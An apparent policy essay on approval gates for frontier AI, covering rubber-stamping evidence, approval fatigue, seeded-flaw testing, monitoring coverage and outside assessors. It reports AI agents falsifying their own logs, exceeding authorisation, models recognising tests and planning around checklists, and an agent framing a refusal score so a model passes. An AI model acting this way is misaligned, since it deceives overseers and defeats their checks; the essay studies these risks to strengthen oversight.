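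An approval gate also needs accepted ways to measure the danger. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, and they know how to detect it and estimate its frequency from a trial. Nobody has a comparable measure for the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe. Red-teamers mostly test for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. They consider the lack of good measures perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval regulation for AI. Testing has improved since 2024, but Apollo couldn't draw a conclusion from Astra's good behaviour, which suggests that the obstacle is still there.

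The fourth condition is that the regulator can see whether the company did the tests. In the United States, drug trials on people need FDA clearance before they begin, and hospitals and outside scientists take part. AI developers do most of their testing in private. Even drug companies become less reliable once they have approval. For drugs approved in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised five years later. An AI regulator that accepted promises of later testing would need some way to enforce them.

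It should also be hard to develop or sell a product in secret. Drug companies need doctors to prescribe their products and insurers to pay for them. A large AI training run needs a data centre, where the computing provider can see it, but a short RL run on an existing model is easier to hide. A failed drug does no harm if it is never sold, but an unreleased AI model can still attack outsiders or be obtained by people who would misuse it, and a rule that applied only to release would miss both dangers.

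Drug regulators get a great deal of help from other institutions, including medical professions with their own standards and courts that award damages, while AI has few equivalent institutions. Governments can provide extensive supervision if they choose to, as in banking, where American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

The FDA also has the legal power to refuse a drug, which Carpenter and Ezell treat as part of the definition of approval regulation. Neither California nor the EU gives a regulator that power over a frontier model before its training or release. A government that did might worry that developers would move abroad. Drug regulation offers some reassurance, because Europe's weaker rules became stricter over time and did not drag American standards down. But a dangerous AI model released in another country may still harm people in the United States, who are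 fairly safe from a bad drug sold only abroad.

Carpenter and Ezell don't think these problems rule out approval regulation for AI. American drug law began in 1906 without a general power to block new drugs. Regulators gained that power in the 1930s, and from 1962 companies had to prove that their drugs worked. But the law improved partly because of disasters, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might be hard to recover from. AI regulators may not be able to learn from their mistakes at the same pace as drug regulators did.

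### What carries over to AI

Surgery produced the best evidence partly because surgeons operate so often. Frontier AI releases are too rare for a similar study. Suppose a gate halves the share of releases that cause serious harm, from 4% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 1,140 releases with a gate and 1,140 without. If developers worldwide made 50 such releases a year, the study would take more than 45 years. Researchers could learn much sooner from small, frequent decisions, such as whether to give an AI agent access to a new system, but those results might not apply to the largest runs.

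An AI system may also be able to read a checklist and plan around it, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out. None of the older gates had to solve this problem. A surgical infection, for example, can't plan around a surgeon's checks. Older industries are therefore a better guide to checking a developer's equipment and paperwork than to judging a model's intentions.

| | Other industries | AI training | AI release | What transfers |
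|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well do people understand the hazard? | Well for infections and liver damage, less well for new flight software | Well for isolation and security, poorly for the new model's behaviour | Better, because people can test the model, but it may recognise the tests | Short checklists for known faults |
| How often do similar decisions recur? | Very often in surgery and software, rarely for new aircraft | A few very large runs, many smaller ones | A few major releases, many updates | Statistics on small decisions, but not on the largest |
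| How fast does feedback come? | Minutes for some software faults, weeks for surgery, sometimes years for drugs and aircraft | Minutes with good monitoring, months if staff miss the signs | Days for obvious faults, months or longer for gradual harm | Quick correction of visible faults, if the harm is reversible |
| Who can refuse? | The surgical team, a company's board, or a government regulator | The developer's own approver | The developer's own approver | An outside veto, only if a law or contract creates one |

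## Do human approvers judge for themselves?

An approver can have the power to refuse and still approve everything she is sent. Rubber-stamping means approving something without forming one's own judgement, and it is hard to detect because careless and careful approvals look the same in the record. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on the people who approve AI training runs or releases. The closest evidence comes from studies of statisticians, radiologists, airport screeners and students, and most of it suggests that people adopt a proposal more readily than they realise.

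### Fifty analysts and an agent with a hidden preference

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tests the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Researchers asked 50 professional analysts to use the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to study a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advice service for farms, and its board wanted to know whether to offer the service to every farm or end it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth keeping, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

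In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), the analysts had to make four choices before they could recommend anything. They could measure crops per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and compare farms' adjusted results or their changes over time. They could study all the member farms or only those using the service, and weight farms equally or by production. Both options were defensible for each choice. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly for that option and give way if the data contradicted it.

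Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, report that the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched it about half the time by luck. Let f be the share of choices that the agent's preference settled, and suppose the analysts matched it by luck on half of the rest:

f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.86, so f = 0.72.

The coin flips therefore determined nearly three-quarters of the choices. Agreement ranged from 81% on which farms to include to 92% on how to measure productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

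Having an opinion beforehand gave analysts limited protection from the agent's influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other side, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Research experience, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference to the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网.

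The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that this effect missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in the main analysis (p = 0.069). By then the analysts had their own numbers and the board's target to check the agent's advice against.

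But the agent had already helped to shape those numbers. Its preferences on the four earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. This is the result that should worry an approver most, because an analyst could resist the agent's advice at the end and still reach a conclusion that depended on a coin flip at the beginning.

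Most analysts did not seem to notice. Afterwards, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. An approver's own account is therefore poor evidence of whether she made up her own mind.

### How far the 86% carries

The trial measured analysts' deference to the agents rather than their mistakes. As TecnoAndroid points out, both options were reasonable, so an analyst who accepted a good argument for one of them did nothing wrong. The researchers also made the agents' preferences stronger than they might be in ordinary work. An agent that presented the best case for both options, or asked for the analyst's view first, might have had less influence.

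The trial had no randomised group working without AI. Eleven other analysts chose to work without it, and six of them made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The eleven also took longer, a median of 90 minutes against 65. Mediafax reports that they had less experience on average, so the difference can't be due to the agent alone. The missing control group matters less for the 86% figure, because the coin flips created two comparable groups for every choice.

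Deferring to the agent may have been sensible if it really did prevent errors. But the approver's judgement is supposed to be a separate check, and a company gains little from a second opinion that copies the first. Copying would matter even more if several teams used the same model, because its preferences could lead people to agree while they thought they had worked independently.

Another experiment suggests that advice does not always change behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) recruited 600 people, a quarter of them as advisers. The others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with a human adviser, and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how people split the money.

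The two results are compatible. Donors know roughly how much they want to keep, without needing a calculation first. The analysts faced technical choices with no obvious answer, and the agent did the work. An approver at an AI developer is usually in a position like the analysts' when she reads the test results, and closer to the donors' when she decides how much risk is acceptable.

### When the advice is wrong

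In five other experiments, Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues asked 3,132 people difficult questions and always let them answer "I don't know". TecnoAndroid reports that people gave that answer much less often when an AI suggested a wrong one. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

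Psychologists had found similar behaviour long before modern AI. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that was supposed to report important events. When the computer failed to report an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. When the computer recommended something that the other instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

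Expertise doesn't always help. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers were worse at detecting difficult cancers with it. Unmarked areas may have looked safe to them. An approver could make the same mistake with a summary that lists no problems.

Experts may also be worse at recognising when they have been influenced. In an older experiment described by The Transmitter, estate agents valued property after seeing a listing price that researchers had manipulated. The price influenced them as much as it did students. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

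The evidence is mixed on whether making one named person responsible reduces rubber-stamping. In a second study, published in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues told some students they would have to justify their performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and those students made fewer errors of both kinds. In a 1998 experiment with professional pilots, however, telling them they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for working well with the automation did better. These results give some support for naming an approver, but less for expecting that being named will, by itself, change how an experienced executive reads a report.

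### Deferring to colleagues

People also defer to other people who know more than they do, often for good reasons. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (actual control over the decision). A manager who knows too little to choose between the options will usually accept a subordinate's suggestion if their interests are similar enough.

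In a simple version of their model, suppose Joan Pryce, the approver at the invented company Tarn, works out the right answer for herself in 30% of cases, and her engineers know what they want in 90%. Pryce then makes the real decision in 30% of cases and the engineers make it in 63% (0.7 × 0.9), although she signs every form. She can increase her share only by learning more about the projects.

Aghion and Tirole's argument is theoretical, but it explains why a company might be comfortable with people deferring to each other a great deal. Engineers usually want the product to work, and an approver who has known them for years can tell when one of them sounds unsure. She has less to go on when an AI agent makes the recommendation, and deferring to it is much less reasonable if it has goals its developer didn't intend.

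### Policies that assume people will notice

Governments have often relied on human oversight as a safeguard without checking whether it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some banned fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the software, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them. Officials often follow bad advice from software, and when they overrule it, they are frequently wrong.

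He also argued that the policies can make things worse. An agency may adopt faulty software more readily if it can point to an official who checks every decision, and that official may end up in the moral crumple zone described earlier. Green wanted agencies to show, before adopting software, that it was suitable and that the proposed human oversight worked.

Most of the software he considered helps officials make many similar decisions about individuals, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Frontier AI releases are rarer, and each gets more time and staff, so his conclusion about people's abilities may be too pessimistic for a well-supported approver. But his demand for evidence seems right. A developer that relies on a human approver should be able to say how often she catches a serious fault, and none appears to have published this figure.

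### Permission prompts

Anthropic's *How We Built Claude Code Auto Mode* (March 2026) reported the best-known approval rate for AI agents: users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Programmers may see dozens of these prompts in a day. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for when users get too many prompts and start clicking yes by reflex.

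A rate of 93% doesn't prove that users were doing this, since most of the actions were probably harmless. The share of harmful actions they refused would be more useful to know. Suppose a programmer sees 60 prompts a day, and one in 3,000 asks her to approve a harmful action. She will see one of these about once every 50 working days. If she clicks yes every time, she will be right 99.97% of the time but will approve every harmful action.

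Many users stop answering approval prompts altogether. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still paying attention but had moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in.

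Huang and Zhou recommend that software block the most dangerous actions, allow the low-risk ones, and ask a person about the rest. They would sort actions by how much damage each could do and whether anyone could undo it.

An approver who makes go/no-go decisions on four releases a year is unlikely to tire of them, so fatigue is a smaller problem for her than for the programmer. But if 5% of releases are seriously flawed, she will see a flawed one only about once every five years, so she gets far less practice than the programmer at recognising serious flaws.

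### Why people miss rare faults

People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). They asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects on a cluttered background, and varied how many of the images contained a tool. The task was a little like checking luggage on an X-ray screen.

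| Images containing a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

The volunteers in the last group had become used to finding nothing and gave up sooner, although the tools were no harder to see. In some later experiments, many of these misses turned out to be hasty responses that people would correct if given the chance. In others, the effect persisted even when people could correct themselves.

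Experts doing their normal work also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

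These percentages don't apply directly to an approver reading reports. A radiologist makes each decision quickly, from an image, and knows what cancer looks like. An approver has more time and can ask for another test, but her task is harder in one way, because the flaw may be an omission or something nobody has described before. The effect of expectation probably does apply to her. Someone who has approved 20 sound projects in a row is likely to stop looking sooner on the next one.

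Reviewing scientific papers is closer to an approver's work. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent papers with nine major and five minor planted errors to 607 reviewers for the British Medical Journal. In the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors, or 29%. Training improved their detection only slightly. The errors were not rare, so the reviewers missed them for other reasons, such as lack of time or the difficulty of reconstructing a study from a written account.

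The average is less discouraging than it looks, because a reviewer or an approver can still recommend rejection after finding only one or two major errors. But it does suggest that a competent reader can easily miss a second or third serious problem in a report.

### Measuring misses with planted cases

A company can't count the faults its reviewers miss. Researchers get around this with seeded-flaw tests, in which they plant faults they already know about. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed using planted errors to estimate how many real ones remained in a program.

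For example, suppose a company plants 20 errors in a program. Reviewers find 8 of them, along with 6 real errors. They have found 40% of the planted errors, so if the real ones are equally hard to find, the program originally had about 15:

6 / (8/20) = 15.

About nine real errors would remain. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the reviewers' true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%, which would put the original number of real errors between about 9 and 31. The estimate will also be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, as they often are.

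The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses a similar method at airports. As Pistillo and colleagues describe, it projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray screens and records how often the screeners spot them. Screeners also see apparent weapons more often as a result, which may help keep them alert. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found in 2016 that the TSA had incomplete testing data and wasn't making full use of it.

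In 2015, undercover investigators got fake weapons or explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked findings reported by ABC News. These tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so they don't give a miss rate for screeners looking at X-rays. They do show that a check can perform very badly while looking normal to the people passing through it.

Clinical laboratories in the United States have to analyse check samples whose correct results they don't know. For most tests, they receive at least five of these samples three times a year and must get 80% right. They have to treat them like patients' samples, and can face sanctions if they fail. But they usually know which samples are checks, and this affects how they perform.

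In a 1985 study, Hansen, Caudill and Boone had methadone clinics send prepared urine samples to 13 laboratories as if they came from patients. Some laboratories detected cocaine in every sample that contained it, while others missed it every time. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests. An approver who knew which week to expect a seeded-flaw test would probably also take more care that week, so the test wouldn't measure how well she usually reviews. AI models, too, may behave differently when they recognise a test.

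Pistillo and colleagues propose such tests for approvers at AI developers. They found no published tests of this kind for the people who review flagged agent activity. Apollo Research has tested the AI monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI use by planting failures in real records of agents' work. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate the human review that follows, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

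### How much of the work people still see

At Anthropic, AI agents now do much of the work that human approvers have to judge. Pistillo and colleagues report that by August 2026 agents led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. An agent leads a task if it does most of it from start to finish after a general request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the results. By November, Claude had written more than 90% of the code Anthropic was adding to its systems.

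Anthropic's own September account gives the same figures for the work its agents lead, and notes that the company used its own models to make the ratings. This measure of how much agents do therefore depends partly on an AI model's judgement. OpenAI, using a different measure, reports that its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in November. Neither company's figures show how much of the research is good, or how much of it an approver would need to understand.

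People review very little of this activity directly. Pistillo and colleagues put the share at less than 0.01%, and their estimate for Anthropic is much lower still. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of an agent's work) each week, which is about one or two in every thousand. The total must then be between 50 million and 100 million. People review about 50:

50 / 100,000,000 = 0.00005%, and 50 / 50,000,000 = 0.0001%.

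They infer from OpenAI's figures that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions went to a person for review. OpenAI did not publish that percentage.

These estimates cover only dedicated safety review, so they leave out engineers who read their own agents' code as part of their work. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform. Human review of a small percentage may be enough if the AI monitors reliably pick out the cases that need it. But if the monitors miss the same problems as the agents, people will never see the cases that matter most.

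Anthropic has acknowledged that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand, or use a model's help on work that affects whether its tests can be trusted. Outsiders can't easily judge how common this is. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was the most extensive independent one so far, according to Pistillo and colleagues, but the published version omits most of the decisive evidence.

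An incident could also produce more flags than people can review, when review matters most. If they kept reviewing 50 a week, 5,000 flags would take them 100 weeks. They would presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody has shown that they could keep up.

### A human signature on an agent's evidence

Senior people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions, which agrees with the two companies' policies described earlier. The Apollo report's summary warns that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents, but its more detailed discussion describes decision-making as the part of AI research that companies have delegated least.

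It is less clear how long this will last. Pistillo and colleagues say developers haven't specified which decisions they will reserve for humans no matter how capable their agents become. In a November 2026 filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it was considering human approval for "certain decisions" as agents do more research, but did not say which. AI agents have also sometimes exceeded their authorisation, so a written rule may not be enough to keep a decision with people.

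Even if a person makes the final decision, agents increasingly make the smaller decisions that lead to it. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users in general decide what to build and the agent decides how. The 50 analysts deferred most on decisions about how to do the work. In a safety test, these decisions include which prompts to use, how many attempts to allow, and how to count an ambiguous answer.

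Choices like these can determine whether a model passes. Astra's laboratory-knowledge score, for example, was 63% or 90% depending on how OpenAI counted refusals. An approver who received only one score would have had little reason to suspect the other existed.

Suppose Tarn has an agent run 1,000 harmful hacking requests through its next model. The model refuses 930, partially answers 30 and fully answers 40. Tarn's rule requires the model to refuse at least 95%. It passes with 96% if the agent counts partial answers as refusals, and fails with 93% if the agent doesn't. The agent reports 96% in its summary and gives a sensible explanation in an appendix, and Pryce approves the release.

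Pryce has read the summary, applied the rule and made the decision herself, so this isn't rubber-stamping in the usual sense. The agent hasn't lied to her either. But her evidence now comes from the agent instead of from people, and she can judge those 30 answers for herself only if she knows to ask for them.

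## How can a gate be strengthened and tested?

Tarn could have avoided the trouble with its agent's summary by deciding in the spring how to count partial answers. If the rule had counted them as failures, the agent would have had to report 93%, and Joan Pryce would have rejected the release.

Many proposals for better gates are similarly modest. In the four-factor model, each raises the chance that a flaw is visible (v), that the evidence reaches the approver (d), that she refuses (r) or that her refusal holds (h). Each also has drawbacks, and a company in a hurry could keep the procedure but remove what made it useful.

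### Six changes inside the company

Writing criteria before the results are in mainly raises r, because an approver who can point to a rule doesn't have to defend a personal judgement against a whole product team. It also raises h slightly, since anyone who overrides the approver has to break the rule openly. Good criteria take experts a few weeks to write, and a sound model will occasionally fail a badly chosen test. The weak point is that a company setting its own criteria can set the bar low, or cover only the dangers that are easy to measure and then treat a pass as permission. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an independent body define a completed review, much as medical researchers register in advance what will count as a successful trial.

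Putting the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed also raises r, but only when the evidence is ambiguous. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that developers shouldn't train AI systems without a strong case that people will stay in control of them, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. An invented example gives an idea of what such a rule costs:

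| Test results | Flawed projects | Sound projects |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly bad | 30% | 2% |
| Ambiguous | 50% | 18% |
| Clearly good | 20% | 80% |

If objectors have to prove danger, the approver stops only the clearly bad projects, catching 30% of flawed projects and delaying 2% of sound ones. If the team has to prove safety, she also stops the ambiguous projects, catching 80% of flawed ones and delaying 20% of sound ones. In 100 projects, five of them flawed, the stricter rule stops 2.5 more flawed projects on average and delays about 17 more sound ones. With the earlier figures of $200 million per delay and $10 billion per disaster, it saves about $24.5 billion and costs $3.4 billion. If a disaster costs only $1 billion, it saves $2 billion, which is less than it costs. Teams should therefore have to prove safety for the most powerful models.

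Teams can also learn to write a persuasive safety case for anything, especially if an AI agent drafts it. A good defence is to make them state what evidence would show that the model is unsafe, and whether they looked for it.

A decision record that includes dissent raises d, because an objection filed with the evidence package can't be dropped before it reaches the decision-maker, as the Thiokol engineers' objections were. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to show who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. An outside supervisor would read the full record and the public would get a summary. Where AI agents ran the tests, the system monitoring them should write the log, since agents in the July incident falsified their own logs. The main drawback is that a candid list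 of objections would be very useful to anyone suing the company, so staff may raise their serious doubts by phone and put only the mild ones in the record.

Protecting people who refuse raises r for the approver and d for the engineers, who might otherwise keep quiet. Toyota lets any worker on the production line pull a cord that stops the whole factory, and nobody may punish them for it. Some people will stop a training run for bad reasons, and stopping a large one is expensive, so a company might ask a second person to confirm each stop within an hour. Retaliation is hard to keep out of promotion decisions, even when a written policy bans it. thezvi reports that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Even if the company was justified, some of their former colleagues may be more reluctant to take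 a problem to outsiders.

Conditions that reopen an approval raise v because evidence that emerges after the decision can still count. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading after a fall of a size fixed in advance, so nobody has to decide in a panic. Such conditions occasionally cause false alarms. Companies can defeat them by setting triggers that no run will ever reach, or by letting the approver renew every fortnight without looking at anything new.

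The last of the six is to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. This raises v if it gives testers more time. Suppose Tarn finishes a new model every 90 days and a full review takes 120 days. After 720 days, it has built eight models and reviewed six. Rosenbacke and colleagues use "review debt" for unresolved findings carried into the next model. They want each developer to commit in advance to what it must finish before the next big step. Under such a commitment, Tarn would have to hire more reviewers or wait.

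They don't claim any particular ratio of the two times is safe, since a long review can still be bad. A developer could also start timing the building late or declare a review finished early, so they want an outsider to measure both times.

Anthropic has adopted a simpler version of this idea. It now waits 14 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. That is long enough to run many tests, but it may not be enough to understand an odd result. In 2026, OpenAI took almost eight weeks to get from its agents' first internet access to a full investigation.

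### Three reviewers and one summary

A company can also add approvers. Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each refuses a flawed project half the time and a sound one 5% of the time. If one refusal is enough to stop a project, the chance of stopping a flawed one is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, and the chance of stopping a sound one is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

The table compares this with other arrangements. Its last column uses the earlier example's costs, with $5 million for each reviewer, and assumes that every refusal holds.

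| Arrangement | Flawed projects stopped | Sound projects stopped | Net value per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50% | 5% | $231 million |
| Three, majority decides | 50% | 0.7% | $229 million |
| Three, one refusal suffices | 87.5% | 14% | $387 million |
| Three with the same summary, one refusal suffices | 65% | 14% | $278 million |

A majority vote catches no more flawed projects than a single reviewer. It prevents almost all the needless delays, but in this example that doesn't quite justify the two extra reviewers. Letting any one of the three reviewers refuse approval is worth much more. Mission control works this way before a rocket launch, when the director asks each station and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. OpenAI's proposed veto for the senior people who review a training run follows the same rule.

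The last row shows what happens if all three reviewers read the same summary, and it leaves out the flaw in 40% of flawed projects. When the flaw is missing, each reviewer refuses only as often as for a sound project, which is 5% of the time. When the flaw is there, each refuses 80% of the time, so each still refuses about half of all flawed projects. The chance that at least one refuses is now:

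0.6 × (1 − 0.2³) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.95³) ≈ 0.65.

Nearly six of those 65 percentage points come from reviewers who refused without seeing the flaw. The company pays for three reviewers and delays as many sound projects as before, but it gets well under half of the extra protection.

The remedy is to give the reviewers different evidence. One could read raw transcripts, another could talk to the testers, and a third could repeat a test. They should also write down their views before they talk to each other. If they use AI agents, using different models would be sensible, because one agent's preferences strongly influenced Anthropic's 50 analysts.

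### Outside advice and outside power

Everyone in the last example works for the developer. An outsider who can only advise may find flaws that staff missed and make sure the approver hears about them. An outsider with stop authority can also halt the run or release if the approver ignores those flaws.

In the four-factor model, suppose an adviser makes sure the approver is told about every visible flaw, which raises d from 0.8 to 1. Suppose a supervisor does the same and also halts half of the visibly flawed projects that would otherwise go ahead. The percentages are the chance of stopping a flawed project.

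| | Ordinary conditions (r = 0.7) | Pressure to launch (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| No outsider | 30% | 13% |
| Outside adviser | 38% | 16% |
| Outside supervisor | 49% | 38% |

The adviser is useful when the approver is willing to listen. Under launch pressure, she adds only three percentage points to the original figure, while the supervisor nearly triples it. The numbers are invented and rest on the assumption that launch pressure doesn't affect the supervisor. Whether it does would depend on who employs her.

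### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, outside evaluators with working access inside a developer. OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September, as ITPro reports. The table gives the main terms from the announcements that thezvi quotes.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
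|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date | Saved versions of the model, records of its attempts, and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
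| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, tests and results | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. They have also provisionally agreed on a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring. Apollo may publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

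In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but critics said the November terms fell well short of it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which would probably make a worried engineer hesitate to contact Apollo.

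Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' announcements support much of the magazine's account. Tomek Korbak, one of the three fired researchers, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak may hold a grudge, but he had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knows better than most people what access investigators need.

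OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because Altman's promise already set a standard of employee-level access. Security is a better argument for OpenAI. AI companies worry that evaluators could take their secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

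That pilot, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, suggests that the terms are improving. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. The two researchers wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Apollo, by contrast, can now explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

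More access won't help much without more time. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had two days on site at first and six in total. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. An approver who receives an outside report should ask how much of it a person checked.

The most important limit for an approval gate is that the terms thezvi quotes don't require any run or release to wait for an assessor's findings. None of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, either. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-on study of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would come closest, since it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

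### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic made its promise before OpenAI did, and its promise is broader. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, while OpenAI's first agreements are short pilots. The two programmes are hard to compare in practice because much less is public about Anthropic's detailed terms.

METR's work on Anthropic shows how an outsider can help decide whether a trigger for stricter review has been met. Pistillo and colleagues cite a METR report that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably with help from the company's own AI systems. That resembles the doubling in speed that would make a model "highly capable" under Anthropic's policy, a threshold the company has said it may soon reach. METR's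 measure differs from the policy's, but it gives outsiders some evidence for judging whether Anthropic has interpreted its rule fairly.

METR still can't stop an Anthropic training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no AI developer that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

### A supervisor who can halt a run

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI evaluators to become supervisors like those who oversee banks. A bank supervisor works inside the bank, but the bank can't cut off her pay if it dislikes her decisions. She can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows these steps in advance.

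In their version, all participating developers would pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to employ the supervisors. A supervisor could halt any action on a short published list: starting a training run above a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set level of ability, or letting agents work outside a sandbox. She would first take a concern to a named senior person, then to the company's board, and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. An emergency stop would be brief unless the independent body extended it.

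This would raise h, because the chief executive couldn't overrule her, and it would add a second chance of refusal. The company could afford the idle chips if she stopped a run by mistake. In the earlier training example, a one-week stop would cost about $6.7 million, compared with roughly $83 million for the whole run. Losing a week to a rival could cost more.

A developer could agree to all this and still make it useless. It might set the computing threshold above any run it plans, or negotiate exceptions until they cover everything important. Supervisors would also depend on the developer's staff to explain what they saw, and some would hope to work there later. Supervisors may also not use their power. The Swiss regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and took many smaller measures, but never used its strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

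The arrangement would at first be a contract, so a developer facing a costly stop could withdraw or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that it would eventually need a law. They point out that American bank supervision also began by agreement, when the New York clearing house examined its members and suspended or expelled those that failed. Amodei wants legislation from the start.

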